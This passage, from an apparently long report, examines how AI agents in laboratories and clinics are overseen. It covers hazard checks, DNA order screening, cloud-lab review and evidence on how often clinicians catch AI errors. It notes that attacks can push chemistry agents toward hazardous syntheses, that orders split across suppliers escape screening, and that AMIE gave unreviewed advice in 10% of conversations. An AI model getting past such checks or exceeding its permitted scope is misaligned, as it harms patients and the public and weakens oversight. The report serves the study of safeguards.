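The checks on the designs did not address problems with the liquids. In its first-round notes, GPT-5 criticized the large variation between wells that should have been identical, which exceeded 40% on some plates. The staff diluted some reagents so the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. Median variation then fell to 17%. People also loaded and unloaded the reagents throughout the project.

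Newer systems give agents more to do. AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument over more than 11,000 steps of biology experiments, according to *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 网易科技. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the robot and instrument programs, while people operated the bench and judged the results.

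An agent with this much freedom needs a gate that keeps track of the experiment's progress. The one in *LabEvolver* (2026) checks whether each action is well formed, fits the current stage of the procedure and is physically possible. For example, it stops a robot arm from picking up a pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube.

### What simulation can't catch

Delley, Coller and colleagues at Google built a system called VERID around a digital twin, a software model of the robot's workspace that includes the position and contents of every container (*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, 2026). The agent's commands must succeed on a copy of the twin before they reach the robot. In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough. The tips spanned 72.0 mm but the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move, and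 the agent used seven tips instead.

The seven tips then caused a problem that the simulator had not shown. Mixing left a film of dye inside them, which added about 40% to the dye in a later transfer. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, but it looked faulty because its readings were lower than the others'. The agent found the cause by repeating the test with a different tip left dry.

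In another VERID test, dye settled at the bottom of the wells, so each step of a dilution carried forward almost 70% of the dye instead of 50%. The agent suspected poor mixing, but an operator had to watch the video to work out what was happening. All of these tests used dye and water. Living cells can also die, clump together or become contaminated, so a biology experiment could differ from its simulation in many more ways.

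A simulation can also start from the wrong information. If a technician puts the wrong reagent in a correctly labeled bottle, the simulated experiment will still run without errors. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) lists other setup errors, such as a plate in the wrong slot, the wrong rack of tips or a missing reservoir. A camera could catch many of these before the run starts, but it couldn't tell two clear liquids apart.

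*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) points out that contamination, sample mix-ups and gradual drift can also invalidate a sound plan. A worn pipette, for example, might deliver 5% less than the robot's log records. *AEGIS* (2026) warns that silent failures like this produce bad data instead of an error message. The agent then uses that data to choose its next experiments, so one faulty part can misdirect a whole campaign.

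Laboratories catch many of these problems with controls, which are samples whose results they can predict. The Toronto team added the same amount of a reference chemical to every well. When its signal was missing from two wells, the agent flagged them as possible failed transfers instead of concluding that those reactions had made no dye. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google experiment in which an agent identified a molecule as an improvement in a screen involving the protein myoglobin, but controls showed that the molecule didn't recognize its target. Google's researchers still review the agent's sequences and protocols and supervise the robots.

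A measurement can also be accurate but insufficient. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unwanted by-product along with the intended compound. The two had the same mass, so the mass spectrometer didn't distinguish them at first, and the system continued to the next reactions and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a different kind of measurement. The Toronto team guarded against this mistake by making a sample of the dye separately and checking that it gave the same signals as the substance in the wells.

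Finally, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can follow a sound protocol, obtain a real measurement and still invent a mechanism to explain it. In the Toronto experiment, an agent could have correctly reported that permanganate made the most dye and then made up a reason. Repeating the measurement wouldn't expose the error, because the measurement was right. Someone would have to design a new experiment to test the explanation.

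## What stops an agent from ordering or running a hazardous experiment?

Suppose an agent requests that a heating block hold a sealed vial of ethanol at 120°C for an hour. An instrument check verifies that the agent may use the block, that the block can reach that temperature and that no one else has reserved it. The request could pass this check and still be dangerous, because ethanol boils at 78°C and the pressure could burst the vial. Catching this danger requires a hazard check, which assesses what the experiment could do to people and equipment. The Toronto team's checks are operational rather than chemical, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so they wouldn't catch it.

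A hazard check inside the agent can prevent many accidents like the one with the vial, where everyone involved would want a warning. Deliberate misuse is harder to stop because the person giving the instructions wants the experiment to go ahead and will try to get past the check. The important checks against misuse are therefore those run by people the user doesn't control, such as the companies that sell DNA.

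### Lists, tables and scores

*ChemCrow* (2023) describes an early hazard check for a chemistry agent. Whenever somebody asked the agent how to make a compound, software checked whether the compound was on international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. If it was, the agent stopped. A second tool summarized a compound's dangers from PubChem, a public chemical database.

A list of forbidden compounds is easy to test and hard to dispute, but it covers very few accidents. It omits ethanol, as well as bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed. Catching dangerous mixtures requires a table of incompatible chemicals. VERID, the Google system with a software model of the robot's workspace, is designed to use one. Delley and colleagues describe rules that reject dangerous combinations of reagents, and limits on how full a container may be and how fast the robot may shake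 it.

The order of steps can matter too. Adding water to concentrated sulfuric acid can make it boil and spatter, while adding the acid slowly to water is much safer. A table of incompatible chemicals doesn't distinguish between the two procedures. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes CLAIRify, a system that restricts the order of steps in a synthesis. It could prevent this kind of mistake if someone had written a rule for it.

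*LabGuard* (2026) turns laboratory rules written in ordinary English into checks that run while a robot works. It also calculates a risk score from the robot's speed, its distance from other objects, the chemical hazard and the uncertainty. The chemical part can account for the contents of each container, their amount and their temperature. But the weights are fixed and chosen by hand, so a robot that slowly and carefully pours the wrong chemical might get a low score. The paper presents the score mainly as a diagnostic, not as a guarantee of safety.

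### Can models recognize a hazard?

Nobody can write a rule for every dangerous experiment, so it would help if models could recognize hazards themselves. LabSafety Bench tests this with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. In the scenarios, a model must identify the hazards or predict what would happen if somebody did something wrong. Of the 19 models in the original evaluation, the best did well on the multiple-choice questions, but none scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios.

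The gap makes sense because a multiple-choice question lists the right answer, while an agent planning an experiment has to think of the danger unprompted. If a procedure has three serious hazards and a model has an independent 70% chance of spotting each, it will find all three only about a third of the time.

Those models are old, and current ones probably do better. Even a high score wouldn't show that an agent is safe at the bench. The scenarios describe what is in the room, while a real agent may have no information about a bottle of solvent left beside the hot plate. A model that can identify a step as dangerous can also include it anyway in pursuit of a good yield. False alarms matter too, as they do with permission checkers.

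Another option is a separate agent whose only job is safety. In June 2026, Kang, Leong and colleagues introduced one for chemistry, El Agente Seguro. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to assess hazards before a researcher approves the limits of a campaign, when nothing has been mixed yet. But the agent would miss a later change of solvent if that change bypassed the approval step, as the Toronto budget change did. The laboratory should repeat the assessment after any change to the chemicals, amounts or temperatures.

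### Why misuse needs outside checks

A safety agent is much less useful against someone who intends harm, because that person can disguise the purpose of the request or switch to a model without the safety agent. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such attacks can get an agent to propose ways of making hazardous compounds, and that the danger is most serious once the agent is connected to an automated laboratory.

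How much models help would-be attackers is disputed. Turner's *AI Can Design and Run Thousands of Lab Experiments Without Human Hands* describes two studies of people with little biology training. In one, by Scale AI and SecureBio, access to language models made them four times as accurate on tasks such as troubleshooting virology protocols. In the other, led by the nonprofit Active Site, AI did not significantly affect whether they completed a complex laboratory workflow, though the group with AI succeeded more often on most individual tasks.

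These results are compatible, because a person can know what to do and still lack the manual skill to do it. But the second result is less reassuring for agents than for chatbots, because a remotely operated laboratory, or cloud laboratory, does the handwork for its customers. If lack of bench skill is what now stops most people, somebody has to check which experiments these laboratories agree to run.

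### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The most developed outside check is on synthetic DNA. A biologist who wants a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes and ships the DNA. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for it. Both steps are necessary because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus.

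Screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids depends on what counts as dangerous. The US government's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023) recommends screening for sequences from regulated organisms and toxins, and eventually for every sequence known to make an organism harmful. The broader screening would be better, but it requires knowing what each sequence does.

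When an agent places an order, the supplier's customer check applies to the account owner. The supplier may confirm that the account belongs to a respectable university without learning that software chose the sequence. The university therefore needs its own check on the agent's orders before they reach the supplier.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American screening rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a funding requirement under President Biden, which President Trump overrode with an order in 2025. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new national policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers.

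To qualify, a supplier must send orders above a minimum length through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. A laboratory could put that list in its permission gate, so that an agent couldn't order from anyone else.

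The policy also covers synthesis inside the laboratory. A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use, according to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The same limit would apply to a job that an agent submits. A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and count against the whole institution.

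As of December 2026, though, most of the policy has yet to take effect. It is being phased in until October 2027, and the deadlines for buyers haven't arrived. Until they do, screening in the United States is largely up to suppliers. Even afterwards, the policy won't bind laboratories and individuals without federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress could close that gap, but neither has passed. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

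*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes a *Science* report in which critics point out other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, although many older ones are already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have enough money for all its new work.

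### When no supplier sees the whole order

Screening is weaker when a buyer divides work among several suppliers. Each supplier sees only its own part, which may look harmless, and nobody compares the parts. This is the mosaic effect again, but here the buyer splits up the information to hide the purpose of the work.

Reporting flagged orders to a central authority helps only if screening flags one of the parts. Records help even if nothing is flagged, because investigators can put the orders together later. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter of June 2026 whose signers included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, makes this argument and adds that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone can trace it. A screening service that worked for many suppliers could compare orders before they shipped, but drug companies might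 object to one service holding so many of their unpublished designs.

A simpler problem is that some suppliers don't screen at all. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% screened and nine in ten of those caught a particular dangerous order, 28% of suppliers would still let it through. The group also wants to keep bad actors from finding out which suppliers those are, which is sensible but means the public can't easily check how well screening works.

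AI-designed proteins are a further difficulty because they may not closely resemble anything on a list. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a method Google DeepMind developed to watermark the proteins its tools design without impairing their function. A supplier could use the watermark to tell where a design came from, but its absence would show very little, since anyone could use a design tool that doesn't add one.

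### Remote laboratories and biosafety committees

The November policy covers laboratories' purchases but not the experiments a cloud laboratory runs for customers. Turner argues that rules for biological research don't account for AI-driven automation and that AI rules don't specifically address biology. A cloud laboratory's own review of its customers may therefore be the main check on a privately funded project.

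Such a laboratory can judge an experiment's risks better than a DNA maker can, because it receives the whole protocol and holds the materials. It can also stop if the results look worrying. A sensible laboratory would verify the customer, ask what the work is for and have a biologist read the protocol. For a project as large as GPT-5's at Ginkgo, staff could review the permitted reagents and amounts once instead of reading every design. Such reviews have the same weakness as DNA screening, because a customer could split the work among several laboratories so that each receives a step that looks routine.

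Universities also have institutional biosafety committees, local panels that review research with engineered DNA and dangerous organisms. A committee normally approves a project as described, which works better for a scientist who follows the description for a year than for an agent that redesigns the experiment every night. For an agent, the committee could approve a list of organisms, genes and procedures, and require a new review for anything outside it. The additional reviews would require more reviewers, though, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT already expects the DNA policy to give biosafety officers a great deal of extra work.

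Federal policy also treats designing an organism differently from making one. A White House policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that purely computational work is generally still allowed, even if it designs new forms of biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make them. A person may need months of laboratory work to get from design to organism, but an LLM agent connected to a DNA supplier or a cloud laboratory can go from designing to making with a single tool call. The university should hold that call for approval.

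### Barring agents or reviewing them

Some researchers would keep agents out of certain work altogether. The best argument is that every review misses something, and a single miss may be too many when an experiment could start an epidemic. Barring agents also gives up less than barring the research, since qualified people can still do it themselves. *Risks of AI Scientists* argues for putting safeguards ahead of autonomy, and *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* says some uses call for caution or should wait.

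The best argument against broad restrictions is that dangerous and protective research overlap. Vaccine developers have to study the pathogen, so a ban broad enough to exclude every dangerous experiment would also exclude much of the protective work. That would do the most harm during an outbreak, when an agent's speed is most valuable. NTI has proposed basing access to each biological AI tool on its risk, instead of restricting everyone.

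Le Cong, a Stanford bioengineer who cofounded two companies that make AI systems for laboratories and medicine, favors letting agents carry out experiments while people set the goals and govern the risks. Cong told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that self-driving cars crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers. The comparison supports using agents for routine work, where a mistake ruins a plate, but it is much less persuasive for work with dangerous pathogens, where the worst accident matters more than the average one. Cong also considers the risk of an AI making a virus relatively low because it would need a human accomplice, but that person could be a technician at a cloud laboratory who doesn't know what the samples are for.

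It seems right to ban agents only from experiments whose failure nobody could contain, and to require review for the rest. Cong recommends telling agents that "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval", but a ban also needs enforcement. A biology laboratory could keep its most dangerous pathogens in a room where the agent controls nothing, much as the Duke physicists never connected their agent to the oven.

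## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

The invented refill clinic assumed that its reviewers would catch 60% of wrong refills. That share, s, determines how much protection review gives. If an agent writes N drafts and a share p of them are wrong, then

**N × p × (1 − s)**

wrong drafts get past the reviewers. Of 1,000 drafts with 3% wrong, 12 get through if s is 60% and 21 if s is 30%. At 30%, the clinic would do just as well with no reviewers and an agent that got 2.1% wrong.

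In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. Between 28% and 97% of the notes contained an error, depending on how strict the standard was. The usual safeguard is that a clinician signs every note, but even at the 28% error rate, clinicians who caught 60% of the flawed notes would still sign 112 flawed notes for every 1,000 drafted.

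### What doctors catch in drafts

Biro and colleagues measured s, the share of errors that reviewers catch, directly by planting errors. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and four of the replies contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, so s was between 25% and 35%. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts unedited. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

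Errors were unusually common in this study. In a clinic where only 3% of drafts are wrong, doctors would have less reason to look for errors and might catch even fewer of them, though they might also take more care with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI drafts and edited nearly all of them before sending. A clinic can't use its edit rate as a substitute for s, however, because the drafts were generally longer than doctors' own replies and many of the edits may have been cuts.

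Review can work much better than this. *For the record* cites research on notes from speech-recognition software, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. Those errors are probably easier to find than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes no sense and the doctor remembers what she said. A language model's mistakes usually read fluently, and when it omits something, the text gives no sign of it.

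Reviewers also differ a lot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which 12 radiologists looked for words missing from reports. They caught 62% of the missing words on average, but individual radiologists ranged from 42% to 92%. The share of errors a hospital catches may therefore depend on who is on duty.

The best evidence from live care comes from 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinicians could press a button to get GPT-4o's comments on their notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,469 of these encounters, which physicians reviewed. They found 115 in which the model had given potentially harmful advice, though the concern was usually minor. Clinicians followed the harmful advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. Follow-up reviews found that no patient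 came to harm as a result.

So s, the share of bad advice that clinicians recognized, is at most 42%. It may be lower, because clinicians may have ignored some bad advice without recognizing that it was bad. They changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of all encounters, counting both good and bad advice.

None of these studies had doctors approve orders that an agent had prepared. A wrong potassium dose might be easier to spot than a wrong sentence in a long message, but it might be harder if the approval screen doesn't show the blood test result.

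### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which Qazi and colleagues tested how far bad AI advice misleads doctors. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases, but only for half of the physicians.

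Physicians given error-free advice got the leading diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for physicians given bad advice on three of their six cases. The 76.1% covers all six cases, including the three with good advice. If the second group did as well on those three as the first group did, they were right on only about 62% of the cases with bad advice. Using the trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points lowers that estimate to about 54%.

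Both numbers are probably too favorable as estimates of s. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians avoided the errors by never reading them, which a reviewer who must approve a draft can't do. The trial shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it.

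Experience helps reviewers somewhat in catching mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

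| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with good suggestions, so a hospital that tested its reviewers only on correct drafts wouldn't discover the difference.

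A reviewer can make the same mistake as an AI assistant without having relied on it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses, but the physicians could see them in only some of the consultations. When the assistant was wrong, physicians made the same mistake 55.8% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they didn't. The difference could be due to chance, and much of the overlap came from hard cases that misled both the physician and the assistant.

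Human reviewers are less likely to catch a model's mistakes if they tend to fail on the same cases as the model. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that a hospital should measure both how accurate a model is and how often the model and the hospital's clinicians fail on the same cases. In their invented example, clinicians get 9.5% of cases wrong and the model gets 7.5% wrong. Both are wrong on 1.5% of cases, about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent.

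Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital do this audit before deploying the tool, and not deploy it if the overlap in errors is more than, say, 1.2 times what chance would produce. They calculate that a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases, so the audit will identify bad pairings more often than it confirms good ones.

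There is also some evidence that doctors don't simply copy what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' information for specialists. It found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but only weak evidence that these doctors would have caught an error, because the trial didn't plant any.

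### Trust, fatigue and lost skill

A reviewer with automation bias accepts errors they could have found, because checking takes effort and the machine is usually right. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. The bias tends to grow as the machine improves. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations without incident will review the next one less carefully.

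If reviewers check less carefully because a model has improved, they can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose a new model halves the error rate from 3% to 1.5%, but the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch (s) falls from 60% to 30%. The number of wrong drafts that get through then falls only from 12 per 1,000 to 10.5.

Alert fatigue occurs when most warnings are false or unimportant and people learn to dismiss them all, including the ones that matter. Zheng and colleagues noted that clinicians override about 90% of untailored drug-interaction alerts. Many of those overrides are right. But if one alert in 20 matters, a doctor who dismisses every alert is right 95% of the time and still misses every dangerous interaction.

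The Kenyan clinics may have had a similar problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial in 2025, the model automatically gave a red alert when it classified a clinician's plan as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. They didn't establish why clinicians responded as they did, and a shortage of time could lead to much the same responses as fatigue.

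A doctor may approve an agent's wrong order because its orders are usually fine (automation bias), then a minute later dismiss a correct warning about that order because the warnings she sees are usually wrong (alert fatigue).

Loss of skill develops more slowly. The reviewer is attentive and suitably skeptical of the machine, but no longer knows enough to find the error. Medical Economics reports that this has already happened to endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. If an agent writes all of a ward's potassium orders for five years, new doctors there may never learn to notice a strange one. Fewer alerts and shorter shifts wouldn't fix that, but having doctors write some of the orders themselves might. A 75-minute trial can't detect such a slow decline, so the measured values of s may be too optimistic for a hospital that has used agents for years.

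### When the model does better alone

Reviewers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. The best-known evidence is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without a language model. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

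The physicians with access therefore got very little of the available benefit. Some may have asked the model unhelpful questions, and others may have seen a good answer and preferred their own. People often distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate than they are, and *Medical Economics* reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. In a later trial, GPT-4 did help physicians with decisions about treatment and other management. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they scored higher with it but took longer, and still didn't automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

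This finding isn't a good reason to remove doctors from real care, because it rests mainly on written cases and on GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The writer of such a case has already selected the relevant facts, while a doctor in a clinic has to find out, for example, that the patient stopped taking her tablets. Current models are much stronger and would probably beat unaided doctors on written cases by a wider margin, but that wouldn't show how well the models find facts they haven't been given.

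Pharmacists provide a counterexample. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested reviewers on 40 invented cases containing 90 medication errors and other drug problems. Pharmacists with a model identified these problems 32% more accurately than pharmacists without one, and did better than the model alone. Lists of drug problems are easier to combine than diagnoses, because if the pharmacist finds one interaction and the model finds another, both can be reported, whereas someone has to choose between two different diagnoses.

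A 2026 meta-analysis that Amoei and colleagues cite found that teams of a human and an AI don't reliably outperform the better of the two working alone. This is another reason for a clinic to count the correct drafts into which its reviewers introduce errors.

### Google's guardrailed AMIE

AMIE is Google's experimental system for conversations with patients. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that interviews the patient but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician, who reviews the case later.

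The system asks about the patient's symptoms and history, lists possible diagnoses and asks more questions to choose between them. It then summarizes the conversation and lets the patient correct the summary. Before any message goes out, a second model checks it for individual advice and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times. The system then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. The physician sees both beside the full transcript, can edit them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

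To test this, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had conducted each interview.

AMIE withheld individual advice in 90% of conversations, compared with 72% for the early-career doctors. In the other 10%, the patient received advice that no physician had reviewed, so the second model, the permission checker, failed roughly that often. AMIE did best on diagnosis, ranking the correct condition first in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors. But it never asked about roughly a third of the warning signs it should have. To catch this, the reviewing physician has to notice that a question is missing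 from a long transcript, which is harder than correcting a wrong answer.

The reviewers accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Their edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They helped more when the drafts were weaker, improving the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career doctors' cases. Independent physicians also thought the reviewers had often failed to edit the notes appropriately.

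The study is therefore better evidence for the workflow than for reviewers' ability to catch mistakes. Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation in an earlier study, and physicians did the review before the patient was supposed to hear any diagnosis. But the researchers planted no errors, so the study can't be used to estimate s. It also relied on text chats with actors and used an early-2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that it probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

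### Evidence beside the draft

Reviewers might catch more mistakes if software showed them where to look. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built software that marks doubtful sentences in an AI-written summary and highlights important sentences in the original record that the summary seems to leave out. In 75 reviews by clinicians, the share of omissions identified rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose less, to 60.3%.

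The result is promising, but the test was small, and the software's usefulness depends on the length of the record. It highlighted 29% of the original sentences for conversations between doctors and patients, but more than 60% for hospital stays. A doctor checking a hospital stay would therefore have to reread most of the record or start ignoring the highlights.

It is less clear that showing reviewers the model's reasoning helps them catch its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases, either with no help or with GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those without help. But when GPT-4 was wrong, they followed it 30% of the time, about as often as radiologists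 who saw only the diagnosis. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed GPT-4's first choice 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong.

The reasoning seems to have helped radiologists accept good answers more than it helped them reject bad ones. The ranked list is a warning to designers because it looks like careful medical practice but apparently made people less careful. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and images meant to explain the AI's advice gave no significant protection.

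A doctor reviewing a potassium order would probably find the latest blood test and kidney result more useful than the agent's argument for the dose. She can check a number against her own knowledge, but a fluent argument may simply persuade her.

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a model's draft themselves or telling the model what to change. Telling the model what to change took less effort but introduced errors, so a doctor who asks an agent to revise an order should also have to approve the new version.

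### Judging first, or screening first

Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's. If the two disagree, the case goes to an independent second clinician. This should reduce automation bias, since a doctor can't copy an answer she hasn't seen. But it loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save, because the doctor has to work out every potassium dose herself. It seems better suited to difficult diagnoses than to routine refills.

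The software should also keep the clinician's diagnoses out of the model's input, because a second opinion is worth much less if the adviser has read the first one. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested ways for 70 clinicians to work with AI on diagnoses. Amoei and colleagues report that in a later analysis of 58 cases from this trial, the model gave every one of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first.

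Telling doctors to think harder may not help. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which medical students who were taught cognitive forcing, a technique of pausing to consider alternatives, made just as many diagnostic errors.

A second model could also select which drafts a doctor should check. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic. Physicians judged 357 of the assistant's responses wrong, and the second model flagged 322 of them, or 90%. It also flagged 5% of the correct ones.

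If those rates held for the 1,000 drafts with 3% wrong, the model would flag 27 wrong drafts and 52 correct ones. A doctor could then read 79 drafts carefully instead of 1,000 quickly. If she still caught only 60% of the errors in the drafts she read, 14 wrong drafts would get through in total, slightly more than if she had read all 1,000. If the extra time let her catch 80%, only about 8 would. About a third of the flagged drafts would be wrong, which would also give her a good reason to keep looking.

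The rates might not hold, since the Mayo study was retrospective and its assistant was wrong much more than 3% of the time. The judge and the assistant also both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share blind spots that a different assistant's errors would expose.

### Test errors and time limits

A hospital can measure its own s by adding deliberately wrong drafts to the review queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the hospital could be fairly confident that s was between 50% and 70%. If one draft in 50 were planted, reaching 100 would take 5,000 drafts. The permission gate would have to block every planted draft, even if the reviewer approved it, so that none could reach a patient.

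Biro and colleagues' study shows that planted errors can measure s. It is less certain that they would also raise it. Reviewers who know they will be tested may read more carefully, or they may learn to recognize the tests. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, including omissions.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* proposes setting an expected review time for risky actions and tracking how often reviewers override the agent. Its example of a worthless review is a clinician approving an order in under five seconds. In one simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, 1,000 notes would take 75 hours, compared with 83 minutes at five seconds each.

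A cap on each reviewer's workload would make the staff time needed for review visible. If a doctor may spend two hours a day on reviews at 4.5 minutes each, she can handle 26 notes, so a clinic that produces 200 a day needs eight doctors to review them. The case for a cap is mostly common sense, and it isn't clear how much a cap would raise s. It could do harm if urgent orders had to wait until the next day, so the hospital would need a separate queue for those.

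Review also has to come at the right time. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts checking a log after the agent has acted, but only when staff can easily reverse the actions, there are too many to approve individually, and something reliably detects the unusual ones. Staff can easily redirect a misrouted message, for example, but they can't reverse a drug injection. When an action is irreversible, someone has to review it carefully before the agent takes it, and a hospital that doesn't have time for this should let the agent do less.

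## What must be recorded, and how much of it must be checked?

Anyone who checks an agent's work afterwards depends on the audit trail, the chronological record of what the agent requested, what the gate allowed, who approved it and what happened next. A stranger should be able to tell from it why an order went through and who made each decision.

### One order in the log

Here is what a hospital's log might contain for one potassium order. All the details are invented.

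| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 88213, March 3, 09:02:14 |
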